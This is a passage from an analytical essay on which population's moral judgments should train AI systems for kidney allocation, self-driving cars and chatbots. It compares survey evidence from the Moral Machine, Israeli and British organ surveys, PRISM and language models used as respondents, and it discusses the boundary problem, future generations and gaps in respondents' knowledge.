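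Including everyone affected also raises a logical problem, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that can depend on who belongs to it. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates the solution Goodin defended in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. For example, a kidney exchange could consider admitting pairs from abroad, so foreign patients would have a say even if it never considered doing so. Goodin accepts that, at least as an ideal, this leads to a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

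The case for asking all of humanity therefore rests on the claims that nearly everyone might be affected by nearly any decision and that including the few who wouldn't be does no harm. The first claim is plausible for the car but much less so for a local kidney exchange, unless remote possibilities count. Goodin supports the second by assuming that people vote purely on their interests. Those with nothing at stake would then vote at random and make no difference to the outcome.

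The assumption that unaffected people vote at random does not hold for surveys about values. Most respondents in the kidney study presumably had no personal stake in a kidney exchange, but their moral opinions were far from random, and they nearly always chose the young light drinker with no other illness. Goodin himself concedes that nonrandom votes from unaffected people would be a cause for concern, and one critic argues that expatriates who still vote in their home country may cast such votes. A designer who adds the whole world to a kidney survey may therefore change who gets a kidney, especially since populations differ in their views.

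Some philosophers would instead give a say to those who are subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to the law. This would include the patients and donors who have to follow the exchange's rules. But the people who breathe polluted air don't have to obey the car, so they would have no say in its speed. Arrhenius similarly objects that Swedish law on nuclear plants doesn't bind the Danes who live across the water from one, though they have an obvious interest in its upkeep. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) later worked out the most credible version of this alternative and concluded that it still has problems.

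### A vote on who may vote

A hospital that can't choose between patients, citizens and the whole world might hold a vote, but it would then have to decide who could take part, which raises the same problem again. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) describes this regress in disputes over whether emigrants should have a say in the politics of their homelands.

Political theorists call the question of who should be included in a decision the boundary problem. Arrhenius illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A Unionist might accept a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would see those borders as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be committed democrats, but a vote can't settle their dispute because they disagree about who should vote. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes. He objected to the all-affected principle,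 which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, because it would require a different set of voters for every decision.

Arrhenius replies that Whelan confuses an ideal with a method of making decisions. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but instead of calculating the consequences of every action, they follow rules of thumb such as "keep your promises" and use the ideal to judge whether those rules are good. The all-affected principle can work the same way. A hospital couldn't assemble a new electorate for every decision about a kidney, but it can compare practical options and ask which comes closest to giving patients and donors their proper influence.

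This stops the regress, because the hospital appeals to a principle instead of holding another vote. Someone still has to apply the principle, though, and sensible people will apply it differently. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It counts everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder and proposes that the relative weight of each group be settled democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council, but the proposal is an improvement because outsiders can challenge a published rule for choosing council members more easily than a programmer's private decision about whom to survey.

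### People who cannot answer a survey

Children are among the people with the most at stake, but they can't be respondents. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and democracies exclude children from voting because they supposedly lack the capacity for reasoned judgment. Baum considers excluding them arguably unfair, and it could bias the result where young people have different values. But he thinks it may not matter much if parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children.

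Organ allocation offers some evidence that adults don't neglect children when they set priorities. In the American lung committee's results, the adults who set the weights counted being a child for more than any other attribute. This is only one case, and sick children attract unusual sympathy.

Future people are harder to include. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised" because nobody can vote before they exist. He points out that, strictly speaking, the all-affected principle requires that people's interests be represented, which a guardian can do, as already happens for young heirs and some frail elderly people. A guardian has to know what is good for the person and be willing to act on it even when it conflicts with her own interests. Courts usually find both qualities in close family and friends, but people who will be born in 300 years have no close family alive today. A survey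 could ask some respondents to answer for them, but the system would then learn what the guardians think is in future people's interests rather than what future people themselves value.

This matters much more for the car than for the kidney exchange. A hospital can change its weights next year, though too late for patients who have already missed a transplant, whereas decades of pollution are hard to reverse. Baum notes that people typically value future events and future generations less than the present, so a car that learns only from living respondents is likely to neglect the people who come after them. He considers the stakes extremely high because future generations could vastly outnumber the people alive now. A fixed limit on the car's energy use, with owners free to choose their speed within it, would be more reliable. That limit would be a principle imposed from above, and the argument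 for letting developers, or legislators in their place, decide is most convincing in cases like this.

### What the survey is for

The choice of population also depends on why researchers are conducting the survey. *Why Do You Ask?* (2025), a bioethics paper, distinguishes four reasons for collecting the public's moral judgments: spotting issues, shaping messages that promote adherence and social stability, getting substantive moral guidance, and making the procedure fair. Each reason calls for different respondents.

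To identify issues, researchers need a varied sample more than a representative one. If one dialysis patient mentions the cost of travelling to a distant hospital, that is enough to identify the issue. The first kidney survey partly served this purpose, and online workers were a reasonable group for it, though patients and nurses would probably have noticed other things. Keeping only the three most popular features makes less sense here, because an issue can be important even if few people think of it.

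Messaging for adherence and stability is about whether people will go along with a policy, so researchers should ask the people whose cooperation the system needs. In a kidney exchange these are mainly donors, patients and transplant staff, and for the car they are buyers, other road users and the voters who could ban it. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* gives the destruction of millions of newborn babies' blood samples as an example of what can happen when policymakers don't consider public views. Raw judgments matter here even when they are wrong, because a donor who misunderstands the rules may still refuse to take part. But such a survey should affect how the hospital explains its policy and shouldn't set the weights, because people may be willing to put up with a rule that isn't right.

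Researchers who want moral guidance need respondents who judge well. Opinions may come from serious moral reflection, but *Lessons from HeLa Cells* points out that they may also come from misunderstanding, bias or selfishness. Patients may know things about kidney disease that others don't, but a 70-year-old patient also has an obvious reason to say that age shouldn't count. A mixture of informed citizens, patients and clinicians therefore seems better than any of these groups alone. Even their answers would be evidence about what is right, not proof of it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that policymakers can neither follow the strongest public intuitions nor ignore them, and so proposes combining public intuitions with ethical theory.

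If the aim is a fair procedure, the people affected should be included again, and the 70-year-old's self-interest is no longer a reason to leave him out. He should have a say because the decision is partly about him, whether or not he judges well. In the car case, the same reasoning extends to people in other countries. But having a say need not mean having the power to decide. *Who Should Decide?* separates who has authority over a decision from how they should reach it and what the right answer is. A hospital could consult patients, keep the final decision for itself and still get the answer wrong. A survey that directly sets an algorithm's weights gives respondents much more than consultation, so the choice of respondents needs a much stronger defence.

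### A motive to change the population

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, worries that tying an AI system to a population's views gives people a reason to change either the population or its views. In his starkest example, someone who wants the system to adopt a particular ethical outlook kills everyone who disagrees. A system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt that outlook, because nearly all the survivors share it. Baum imagines one country building a very powerful AI that learns from all living people, and a rival country destroying the first country's population so that only the rival's values remain.

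Laws against murder make this unlikely for ordinary systems, but there are milder methods. People can discourage opponents from taking part, flood them with advertising or false information, or misreport their own views to get a better result. Designers have even more opportunities. They can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or predict which of several defensible survey designs will produce the result they want and choose that one. A designer who wanted young patients to come first could recruit from a website with mostly young workers and truthfully say that the site was cheap. Nothing suggests that the kidney team did this, but nobody could detect it from the resulting weights.

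Changing people's minds can be acceptable, as when someone teaches ethics or tells respondents that a patient's skin cancer probably won't return. Baum argues that society's aggregate values can't be the standard for separating good influence from bad, because the influence helps determine what those values are. If only living people have standing, even a massacre wouldn't break the system's rules, and a designer would need another ethical principle to explain why it was wrong. One of his suggestions is a hybrid in which the system follows society's values only within limits set by a separate principle, such as not significantly reducing people's overall well-being.

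When Baum wrote, few systems of this kind existed and most were for research, so there was little to gain from manipulating them. The motive grows with the stakes, which matters when choosing whom to survey. An advertiser would have to spend a fortune to shift a whole country's average opinion about heavy drinkers, but far less to shift the average opinion among a few hundred kidney patients. Each of those patients might also gain personally from a slightly dishonest answer.

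## How the result changes with the population asked

Someone can manipulate the result by choosing which population to survey only if different populations give different answers. Researchers have asked website visitors, national samples, doctors and language models moral questions about cars, organs and chatbots. Few of them asked two populations the same question in the same way, so many of the differences they report also reflect how they asked.

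### Website visitors and a German commission

The largest of these exercises is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers created in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and decide whom it should harm. The researchers varied nine factors, including the characters' age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team's article in Behavioral Scientist, reports about 40 million decisions by millions of people from 233 countries and territories.

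Visitors mostly spared people over animals and the young over the old. When the team compared answers by country, they found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. In countries where the rule of law is strong, visitors were more willing to sacrifice jaywalkers to protect pedestrians who crossed legally. In other countries, whether a pedestrian crossed legally made little difference. A car that learned from one country's visitors might therefore treat a jaywalker quite differently from a car that learned from another's.

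These visitors were self-selected, and the team describe them as "internet-connected, tech-savvy folks curious about driverless car technology". Forty million answers leave very little random error, but they can't correct for the kind of person who visits such a website. If visitors are fairly typical of the population in one country and an unusual minority in another, part of the difference between the two countries' answers also comes from who visited. The team recommend that governments run their own surveys with representative samples.

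In the same year, a German commission of experts in ethics, technology and law set out to write the first ethical guidelines for automated vehicles. The commission and the public agreed that a car should sacrifice animals to save people. But the public largely approved of sparing children over the elderly, while the commission rejected any discrimination by age. If a commission applied the same rule to kidney exchange, it would remove age, the feature that mattered most to respondents in the kidney exchange study.

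The difference between the experts and the public may partly reflect their different tasks. Visitors chose between characters in a single crash, whereas the commission wrote rules for every car on the road. Someone who would save the child in one crash might still object to a law requiring manufacturers to value people by age. The website's data don't show how many visitors would support such a law.

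The Moral Machine team want policymakers to consult the public without being bound by its answers, and they don't want engineers to code website visitors' preferences into cars. Experts may be better at working out the consequences of a policy, but they can't serve the public's interests without knowing what the public wants. The usual ways of finding out have serious gaps. Telephone polls only reach people who answer the phone and agree to take part, and mostly highly engaged parties notice when a regulator invites comments. A website can reach far more people and vary the cases at random. Regulators who reject the public's view, as the commission did over age, can at least prepare for the reaction and explain their decision.

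The team also suggest using citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. Their example is a document in which the commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. They read these as contradictory opinions, but the commission may have been more consistent than they suggest. Lowering everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash is different from choosing a victim once the brakes have failed, and a person can accept the first and forbid the second.

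Using a crowd's answers to break ties also gives the crowd more power than "consulting" suggests. In the simulated kidney exchange, breaking ties alone substantially changed some patients' chances of getting a kidney. A self-selected crowd seems good enough for spotting issues or anticipating an outcry, but breaking ties needs a better sample.

### Israeli experts and the Israeli public

Two Israeli surveys about kidneys allow a closer comparison because six of their questions were nearly identical. Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, surveyed 604 Jewish adults by telephone. The polling institute drew a random sample of 1,438 households from different kinds of area, and 42% took part. Elalouf (2022), in *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs*, surveyed 25 people chosen for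 their role in deciding who gets an organ, all with at least 15 years' experience. Nineteen were kidney specialists, surgeons or other physicians. The rest included a transplant coordinator, an ethics professor and the chairman of a kidney patients' association.

The two groups gave almost the same answers when asked for the most important criterion. Prognosis, or how much a patient would benefit, came first for 52% of the experts and 51% of the public, and waiting time came first for 24% and 21%. When asked for the least important criterion, 60% of the experts and 44% of the public chose registered organ donor status, for which Israeli policy gives patients extra points.

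The groups differed more when they were asked to choose between two patients. Unlike respondents in the American kidney study, they could also say they had no preference. The table gives percentages in the order A / B / no preference. The public's figures add up to less than 100, presumably because a few people didn't answer.

| Patient A | Patient B | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | Aged 45 | 8 / 8 / 84 | 20 / 5 / 71.5 |
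| 70% chance of success, waited 4 years | 90% chance of success, waited 1 year | 60 / 40 / 0 | 39 / 45 / 12 |
| Registered donor, aged 40 | Not registered, aged 20 | 44 / 16 / 40 | 36 / 20 / 41 |
| Registered donor, 70% chance of another kidney soon | Not registered, 30% chance of another kidney soon | 20 / 76 / 4 | 40 / 36 / 21 |
| Registered donor, waited 1 year | Not registered, waited 4 years | 24 / 76 / 0 | 23 / 53 / 21 |
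| Registered donor, 70% chance of success | Not registered, 90% chance of success | 32 / 48 / 20 | 27 / 51 / 19 |

Each expert accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. The clearest difference is in the choice between a registered donor and a patient less likely to find another kidney. Three-quarters of the experts chose the patient less likely to find one, while the public split almost evenly. The experts may care less about rewarding donors, or they may better understand what a 30% chance means for someone with kidney failure.

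The experts also leaned towards the patient who had waited four years over the one with better odds of success. The public leaned slightly the other way, though that could easily be chance. Elalouf and colleagues say that the public's near-even split seems to contradict its declared preference, because respondents had rated benefit above waiting time. This seems too harsh, since someone can think that benefit matters most in general and still think that three extra years of waiting outweigh a success rate 20 percentage points higher. By Elalouf and colleagues' standard, the experts would be even more inconsistent, because they too put prognosis first and then mostly chose the patient who had waited longer.

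Among people who chose between a registered donor who had waited one year and an unregistered patient who had waited four, 76% of the experts and 70% of the public favoured the patient who had waited longer. The gap is much larger when everyone is counted, because 21% of the public had no preference, an option that no expert took. Most people in both groups disagreed with Israel's point system, which gives the registered donor 2.48 points and the other patient 1.92. The extra points are meant to encourage people to register, so policymakers may have a good reason to keep them anyway.

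The choice between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old supports the earlier worry about surveys that don't let people say that neither patient should come first. Most of the public had no preference, but four in five of those with a preference favoured the younger patient. A survey that forced everyone to choose might have reported a strong public preference for younger patients. We can't tell how far this applies to the American study, where the patients were 30 and 70.

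The narrow age range also makes it hard to say whether Israelis are unusual. In similar surveys in Britain, Australia and the United States, most respondents wanted younger patients to have priority. Elalouf and colleagues suggest several cultural explanations, including Israel's loss of young lives in wars and terror attacks. They also accept that a wider age gap might have produced a stronger preference for the young, which seems the simpler explanation.

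The experts were poor judges of what the public would say. Thirteen of the 25 guessed that the public would put waiting time first, and only two guessed prognosis, which the public did put first. This supports the Moral Machine team's argument that experts who want to respect the public's values have to ask the public what they are.

The public sample left out Arab citizens, who are about a fifth of the population, and 37% of respondents said they held a donor card, compared with 14% of Israeli adults. The excess of card holders may not matter much for these questions, because 43% of them also named donor status as the least important criterion. There is no survey data to make the same check for Arab citizens.

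Different groups of doctors can also give different answers, so a designer who surveys doctors has to decide which ones to ask. Elalouf summarises a survey in which Neuberger and colleagues compared the public, family doctors and hospital clinicians. The public's three main criteria were age, the outcome of the transplant and waiting time. Family doctors chose outcome, age and whether the patient was likely to work afterwards. Hospital clinicians chose outcome, work and not misusing drugs or alcohol.

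### British respondents on livers

Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, recruited 200 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research, and excluded 28 who failed an attention check, leaving 172. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, report more results from the same 172 people, so the two papers count as one survey.

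Respondents considered 13 factors that might give a patient priority for a liver. Almost 93% wanted a better chance of survival to count. Most also wanted to favour patients who were younger, who were likely to take their medication (79%) and who were likely to drink less in future (76%). Only a minority wanted to favour patients with a lower risk of future crime (25%) or a greater future contribution to society (21%).

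The figure for crime is useful because the American kidney survey never asked about criminal records directly. The figure is close to Freedman and colleagues' guess of perhaps 30 in 100, although it concerns predicted crime rather than a past record. The two samples also agreed that age and drinking should count. Some of this agreement may come from recruitment, since both were convenience samples of online workers.

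A randomised experiment in the same survey found that answers from the same population changed with the explanation given for a patient's risk. Every respondent read about two patients, one of whom was twice as likely to lose a new liver within six months. Some read that this patient's immune system was primed to attack the liver, and 92% of them agreed that the other patient should come first. The rest read that the patient was less likely to take anti-rejection medication, and 70% agreed. That gap is about as large as the one between Israeli experts and the Israeli public over the patient who had waited four years.

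If respondents cared only about how long the liver would last, the two versions should have produced the same answer. But respondents may not have believed the second version, in which an AI system had predicted from a genetic test who would skip their medication, and such predictions were right 90% of the time. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues acknowledge that people may doubt that anyone can predict behaviour so accurately.

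The researchers told some respondents that a transplant committee would apply the 13 factors and told others that an AI would. The two groups wanted nearly the same factors, which should reassure people who build allocation systems. Although 69% found AI acceptable for allocating livers, 87% wanted a committee to be able to override it. Respondents were split on how the AI should get its values. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023) report that 41% preferred an AI that learns from past human decisions and 35% preferred one programmed with specific objectives.

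### What people want from language models

Much of the evidence on what different people want from chatbots comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. About 1,500 English-speaking online workers described in their own words how an AI should behave and rated the importance of several qualities, such as safety and creativity. They then talked with language models and scored the replies. The participants included samples matched to the American and British censuses.

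PRISM is less global than its usual description, "75 countries", suggests. The 1,396 PRISM participants that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* were born in 75 countries but lived in only 35. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that only one country represents Africa.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the written descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. They conclude that different people want different things. The percentages are weaker evidence for that than they look, because they count only what came to mind, as in the first kidney survey. Only 21% asked for protection from danger or harm, but PRISM participants in Chen and colleagues' sample gave an average rating of 80 out of 100 to the importance of an AI being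 safe and not risking harm.

Opposite requests are better evidence of disagreement. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest were undecided or mixed. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, or limits on what the AI will say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Respondents even meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted facts that they thought "political correctness" was suppressing, so a design that satisfied the first group could make the third angrier.

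Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for differences between groups, after allowing for other traits:

| Group | Difference in what they asked for |
|---|---|
| Men | 12.5 points less likely to ask for friendliness or kindness |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, 11 points less likely to ask for politeness |
| Latin Americans | 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness |
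| People from Germanic Europe | 21 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty |

They call this analysis exploratory and say it is meant to suggest hypotheses. That caution is warranted because they examined many traits and values, and used the same answers to select the traits and then to test them, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Two people who coded a sample of the descriptions also agreed only moderately on which values were present.

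Chen and colleagues compared what participants said they wanted with how they scored 29,347 replies. Among replies to the same question, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, though length wasn't on the list of qualities that participants rated beforehand. People who said they cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. But they didn't favour replies with the textual features that the researchers had chosen to represent that quality, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety.

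The same population can appear to want different things depending on whether a developer uses its written statements or its scores. If a developer compares one country's statements with another country's scores, some of the difference will come from the method.

### Whether public input changed the models

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 exercise by Anthropic in which members of the American public proposed principles for a language model and voted on them. Such an exercise can compare one public's principles with a developer's own, but it can't show whether another country's principles would have produced a different model. OpenAI's 2025 exercise reached several countries but only people who read English, so it couldn't show what anyone else would have wanted.

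More recently, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used the PRISM descriptions in *Beyond Preferences* to build a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. They had a language model split each description into separate principles, grouped similar principles with a method designed to keep different groups of values represented, and had the language model summarise the most typical principles in each group. They then added principles drawn from another dataset, in which people had compared pairs of replies and explained their choices.

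For comparison, Bell and colleagues produced a second constitution with an existing method that infers principles from people's choices, but not from their reasons or general values. Survey participants strongly preferred the first constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use. The researchers then trained a model on each constitution. The two models performed almost equally well on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the first constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

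The input clearly affected the model's behaviour, but that doesn't mean the population did. The PRISM participants wrote down general hopes before they had used the models, whereas people comparing two replies mostly cared about whether the reply answered the question directly. Bell and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of question. They point out that a model that rarely says anything vile gives people few occasions to object, so principles about serious harm seldom emerge from ordinary comparisons. To test the population's effect, researchers would have to collect principles from two populations using the same questions and train the same model on each set.

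### Language models as respondents

A hospital could avoid choosing a human population by asking a language model which patients should come first. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would answer as people had. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the 28 choices that the 289 American respondents had faced in the original kidney exchange study, which Dickerson also worked on. They repeated the exercise 30 times with each model.

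All eight models agreed with people on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patient profiles, but the order in between differed. People put age before drinking, while Dickerson and colleagues report that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro put drinking first. They also report that the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, which is inconsistent with that finding.

The models disagreed with people more about dependents. In a separate set of 14 choices about age, drinking and dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people preferred those with more. Some other models agreed with people when the patients differed only in their dependents, but disagreed when age and drinking differed too.

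The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 choices, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.3% of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the choices, but the models rarely did. Asking one of these models a thousand times therefore doesn't reproduce the range of answers found by surveying a thousand people.

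Further training on a small set of human decisions often brought models' answers closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often. But most of the added indecision was about cases that people found easy. Newer models have replaced all eight and may answer differently. A hospital that wanted to use one would still have to compare its answers with people's, so it would still have to choose which population to ask.

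### Are populations more different from each other than from themselves?

None of these studies measured this directly, but the Israeli figures allow a rough calculation for the choice that divided experts and the public most. This was the choice between a registered donor and an unregistered patient who was less likely to find another kidney. Among members of the public who answered, 41% chose the donor, 37% chose the other patient and 22% had no preference. The chance that two of them, picked at random, give the same answer is

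0.41² + 0.37² + 0.22² = 0.35

so they disagree about 65% of the time. The corresponding shares for the experts were 20%, 76% and 4%. The chance that a random expert agrees with a random member of the public is

(0.41 × 0.20) + (0.37 × 0.76) + (0.22 × 0.04) = 0.37

which means that they disagree about 63% of the time. A member of the public was as likely to disagree with a neighbour as with an expert, even on the question with the widest gap. The experts were more united, since two of them would disagree only about 40% of the time.

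In PRISM, too, people within each region were deeply divided over whether to mention truthfulness, since about half of all participants asked for it and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to. Knowing more about a particular person also did little to predict which replies they would prefer. Chen and colleagues' best use of personal information improved predictions by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone liked. This is partly because a typical participant held only six conversations, which is too few to estimate anyone's tastes well. The Moral Machine's three clusters are consistent with these results, because they group countries by their overall answers and don't measure how much the people in each country disagree.

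Differences within populations therefore seem larger than differences between them, at least on the few questions where a comparison is possible. The choice of population still matters, because an allocation algorithm has to act on a single answer, and in an evenly divided population a modest shift is enough to reverse it. Among Israelis who chose between the registered donor and the patient with less chance of another kidney, 53% of the public favoured the donor, while 79% of the experts favoured the other patient. In the American study, replacing seven supporters of Tom, the young heavy drinker, with seven supporters of Ruth, the older light drinker, would have reversed the majority for Tom.

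Other choices depend much less on which population is asked. Both Israeli groups gave more weight to four years of waiting than to a donor card, and both most often named prognosis as the most important criterion. A designer who can survey several populations can find out which choices reverse between them, and needs to decide whose answers to use only for those choices.

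## What respondents do not know, and how it enters the result

Different populations can agree because they share a mistake. If patients, taxpayers and website visitors all think that skin cancer in remission usually comes back, a designer who compares their answers will find agreement and no sign of the mistake.

### What is missing

The most obvious gap in respondents' knowledge is medical. Freedman and colleagues picked skin cancer in remission for their survey partly because it is a well-known disease that "may or may not be fatal". Their description leaves out the type of cancer, how far it had spread and how long the remission has lasted, so even a cancer specialist couldn't give a prognosis from it. The specialist would also need to know how the drugs transplant patients take affect the chance of the cancer returning. Respondents had to fill in these details themselves, and two people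 who chose differently may have pictured different cancers.

There is some evidence on past drinking, but it doesn't settle the question. Jung, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Pretransplant and Posttransplant Alcohol Consumption and Outcomes in Kidney Transplantation*, followed 907 Korean kidney recipients for a median of six years. They found no significant difference between drinkers and non-drinkers in transplant failure, rejection, heart disease and stroke, or death. But only 83 recipients were heavy drinkers. Their estimated rate of transplant failure was 1.37 times that of non-drinkers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.69, so heavy drinking might almost halve the risk or more than triple it. The estimated death rate for heavy drinkers was zero, presumably because none of them died, but only about two deaths would be expected in a group that size at the average rate.

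The Korean heavy drinkers also differ from the ones in the American survey. Jung and colleagues asked about the year before the transplant and counted men as heavy drinkers if they had more than 14 drinks a week. The survey's heavy drinkers had 35 a week before their diagnosis. Earlier studies disagree about whether drinking raises kidney recipients' risk of death. For a different organ, *Pancreas Transplant Recipients with and Without Pretransplant Alcohol Use Disorder* compared 439 recipients who had a diagnosed alcohol disorder with 439 similar recipients who didn't. Within three years, 15.1% of the first group and 8.5% of the second had died. That study grouped people by whether they had a diagnosed disorder, not by how much they drank, though many people who have 35 drinks a week may have one. A respondent who is sure either that past drinking ruins a new kidney or that it makes no difference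 is therefore more confident than the evidence allows.

Respondents also lack facts about what some lives are like, such as life on dialysis. Before interviewing 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, told them that dialysis takes many hours several times a week, makes full-time work difficult and can lead to infections, anaemia and depression. They also told them that the average life expectancy on dialysis is five to ten years. By contrast, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, describe a survey whose respondents were told that a patient who did not get the kidney would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year.

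These accounts suggest different answers. If everyone who misses out will die within a year, all patients are about equally urgent and years on the waiting list are a poor guide to need. Four of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees used the five-to-ten-year figure to decide when waiting time should start to count, and one worried about patients reaching the five-year mark. That reasoning is shaky because the figure is an average, so some patients die sooner and others live longer, and because a patient may not have been on dialysis for the whole wait. But it shows that a fact supplied by researchers can directly affect a moral judgment.

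Not knowing what dialysis is like won't always matter. When choosing between two patients on dialysis, a respondent who underestimates how bad it is does so for both. The mistake affects her choice only if the patients differ in a related way, for instance if one is much more likely to be offered another kidney soon.

Facts about causes are harder to supply. Some of the interviewees wanted past behaviour to count because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had done, and one thought it mattered whether the patient had been warned. Evidence like Jung and colleagues' is relevant to the first reason for counting past drinking but hardly at all to the second. Respondents who want to hold patients responsible need to know why the patient drank and whether the drinking contributed to the kidney disease. As Sinnott-Armstrong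 and Skorburg point out, doctors can give a probability that it did, but nobody can be certain. Better-informed respondents would still have to judge under that uncertainty.

Finally, respondents may not know what the system will do with their answers. In the American kidney study, they imagined giving away a single kidney, but the algorithm used their answers only to break ties between equally good sets of transplants. It did this day after day, so a patient who lost one tie could lose the next for the same reason. Three of the 20 interviewees suggested giving features they thought might be unfair little or no weight, or using them only as tie-breakers. Someone with that view might refuse to let age decide who gets a kidney in general but accept it as a tie-breaker. But someone who learned that ties mostly affect patients with type O blood might prefer a lottery. It is therefore hard to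 guess which way this knowledge would move the result.

Respondents may also not have known the waiting list's rules. Someone who didn't know that drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient could easily have imagined a patient who still drank.

### When one feature stands in for another

Respondents often use a fact they have been given to guess at one they haven't. Eight of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees used age to guess how long a patient would live with the kidney. Interviewees used other features in a similar way, and different people drew different conclusions from the same feature.

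| Feature | What interviewees took it to indicate |
|---|---|
| Age | Years of life to gain; risk of a bad outcome after surgery |
| Years on the waiting list | Urgency; time spent suffering on dialysis; a fair place in the queue |
| Past smoking or drinking | How well the patient would look after the kidney; blame for past conduct |
| Obesity | Risk of medical complications; responsibility for one's own health |
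| Working hours after the transplant | Quality of life; future contribution to society |

When respondents use one feature to estimate another, the weight they appear to give it depends on how accurate their estimates are. Suppose a respondent gives a patient one point for every extra year of life and nothing for being young. She guesses that a 30-year-old would gain 30 more years than a 70-year-old, so youth appears to be worth 30 points to her. She also takes off 20 points for heavy drinking, so she chooses a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker by 10 points. If the true difference between these two patients is only 10 years, she should have chosen the older one by 10 points. Her values are the same in both cases, but her mistake about life expectancy makes age outweigh drinking.

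In the American kidney study, where age mattered most, nobody told respondents how many years each patient would gain. The weight on age therefore combines the value they placed on youth itself with the value of the years they assumed each patient would gain. A designer needs to separate the two. If respondents care only about years gained, the algorithm should use a doctor's estimate for each patient, and a healthy 70-year-old shouldn't lose points for his age. If they think the young have a stronger claim even when the benefit is equal, the algorithm should give weight to age itself.

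Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest varying life expectancy independently of age and health. A survey could describe patients aged 30 and 70 who would each gain either 10 or 20 years. If both would gain 10, someone who cares only about years gained has no reason to prefer either. If the 70-year-old would gain 20 and the 30-year-old 10, that respondent would choose the 70-year-old. Someone who values youth for its own sake would choose the 30-year-old in the first case and might do so in the second. It would help to let respondents with no preference flip a coin, as the same researchers do on their website.

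Stating both a patient's age and the years he would gain can produce odd combinations. A 30-year-old who will gain only 10 years must have something else wrong with him, and respondents may guess what it is or disbelieve the figures. Leaving out age avoids this problem but gives respondents other things to guess. Two interviewees, for example, thought that child dependents should count only when the children or the patient were young, with the patient's age as a clue to the children's.

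### Ignorance and other reasons for an answer

A respondent who picks Patient B over Patient C, whose skin cancer is in remission, may have made no factual mistake. The choice can have several explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why she chose Patient B | What might change her choice |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: she thinks the cancer will soon return | Telling her the prognosis |
| Confusion: she lost track of nine facts about each patient | Showing her fewer facts at a time |
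| Bias: she favours patients of her own race | Hiding the patients' race |
| Instability: the patients seem almost equal to her | Asking her again on another day |
| Disagreement: she thinks that a parent should come first | Perhaps a moral argument, but no medical fact |

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose testing for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If a respondent gives a feature great weight when there are nine but none when there are three, the extra detail may have confused her. They admit that such confusion is hard to distinguish from a reasonable view that a feature's importance depends on the others. For example, a respondent who ignores waiting time until she learns that one patient's need is far more urgent than the other's isn't necessarily confused.

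Not knowing a fact can sometimes bring respondents' answers closer to their own values. Most respondents want a patient's race left out, and a respondent who doesn't know it can't directly favour or penalise him for it. But they want a cancer patient's prognosis to count, so hiding it moves their answers further from their values. Whether a gap in someone's knowledge is a defect therefore depends on whether she thinks the missing fact should matter. Respondents will disagree about whether hiding a disputed feature, such as a criminal record, removes a bias or withholds a relevant fact.

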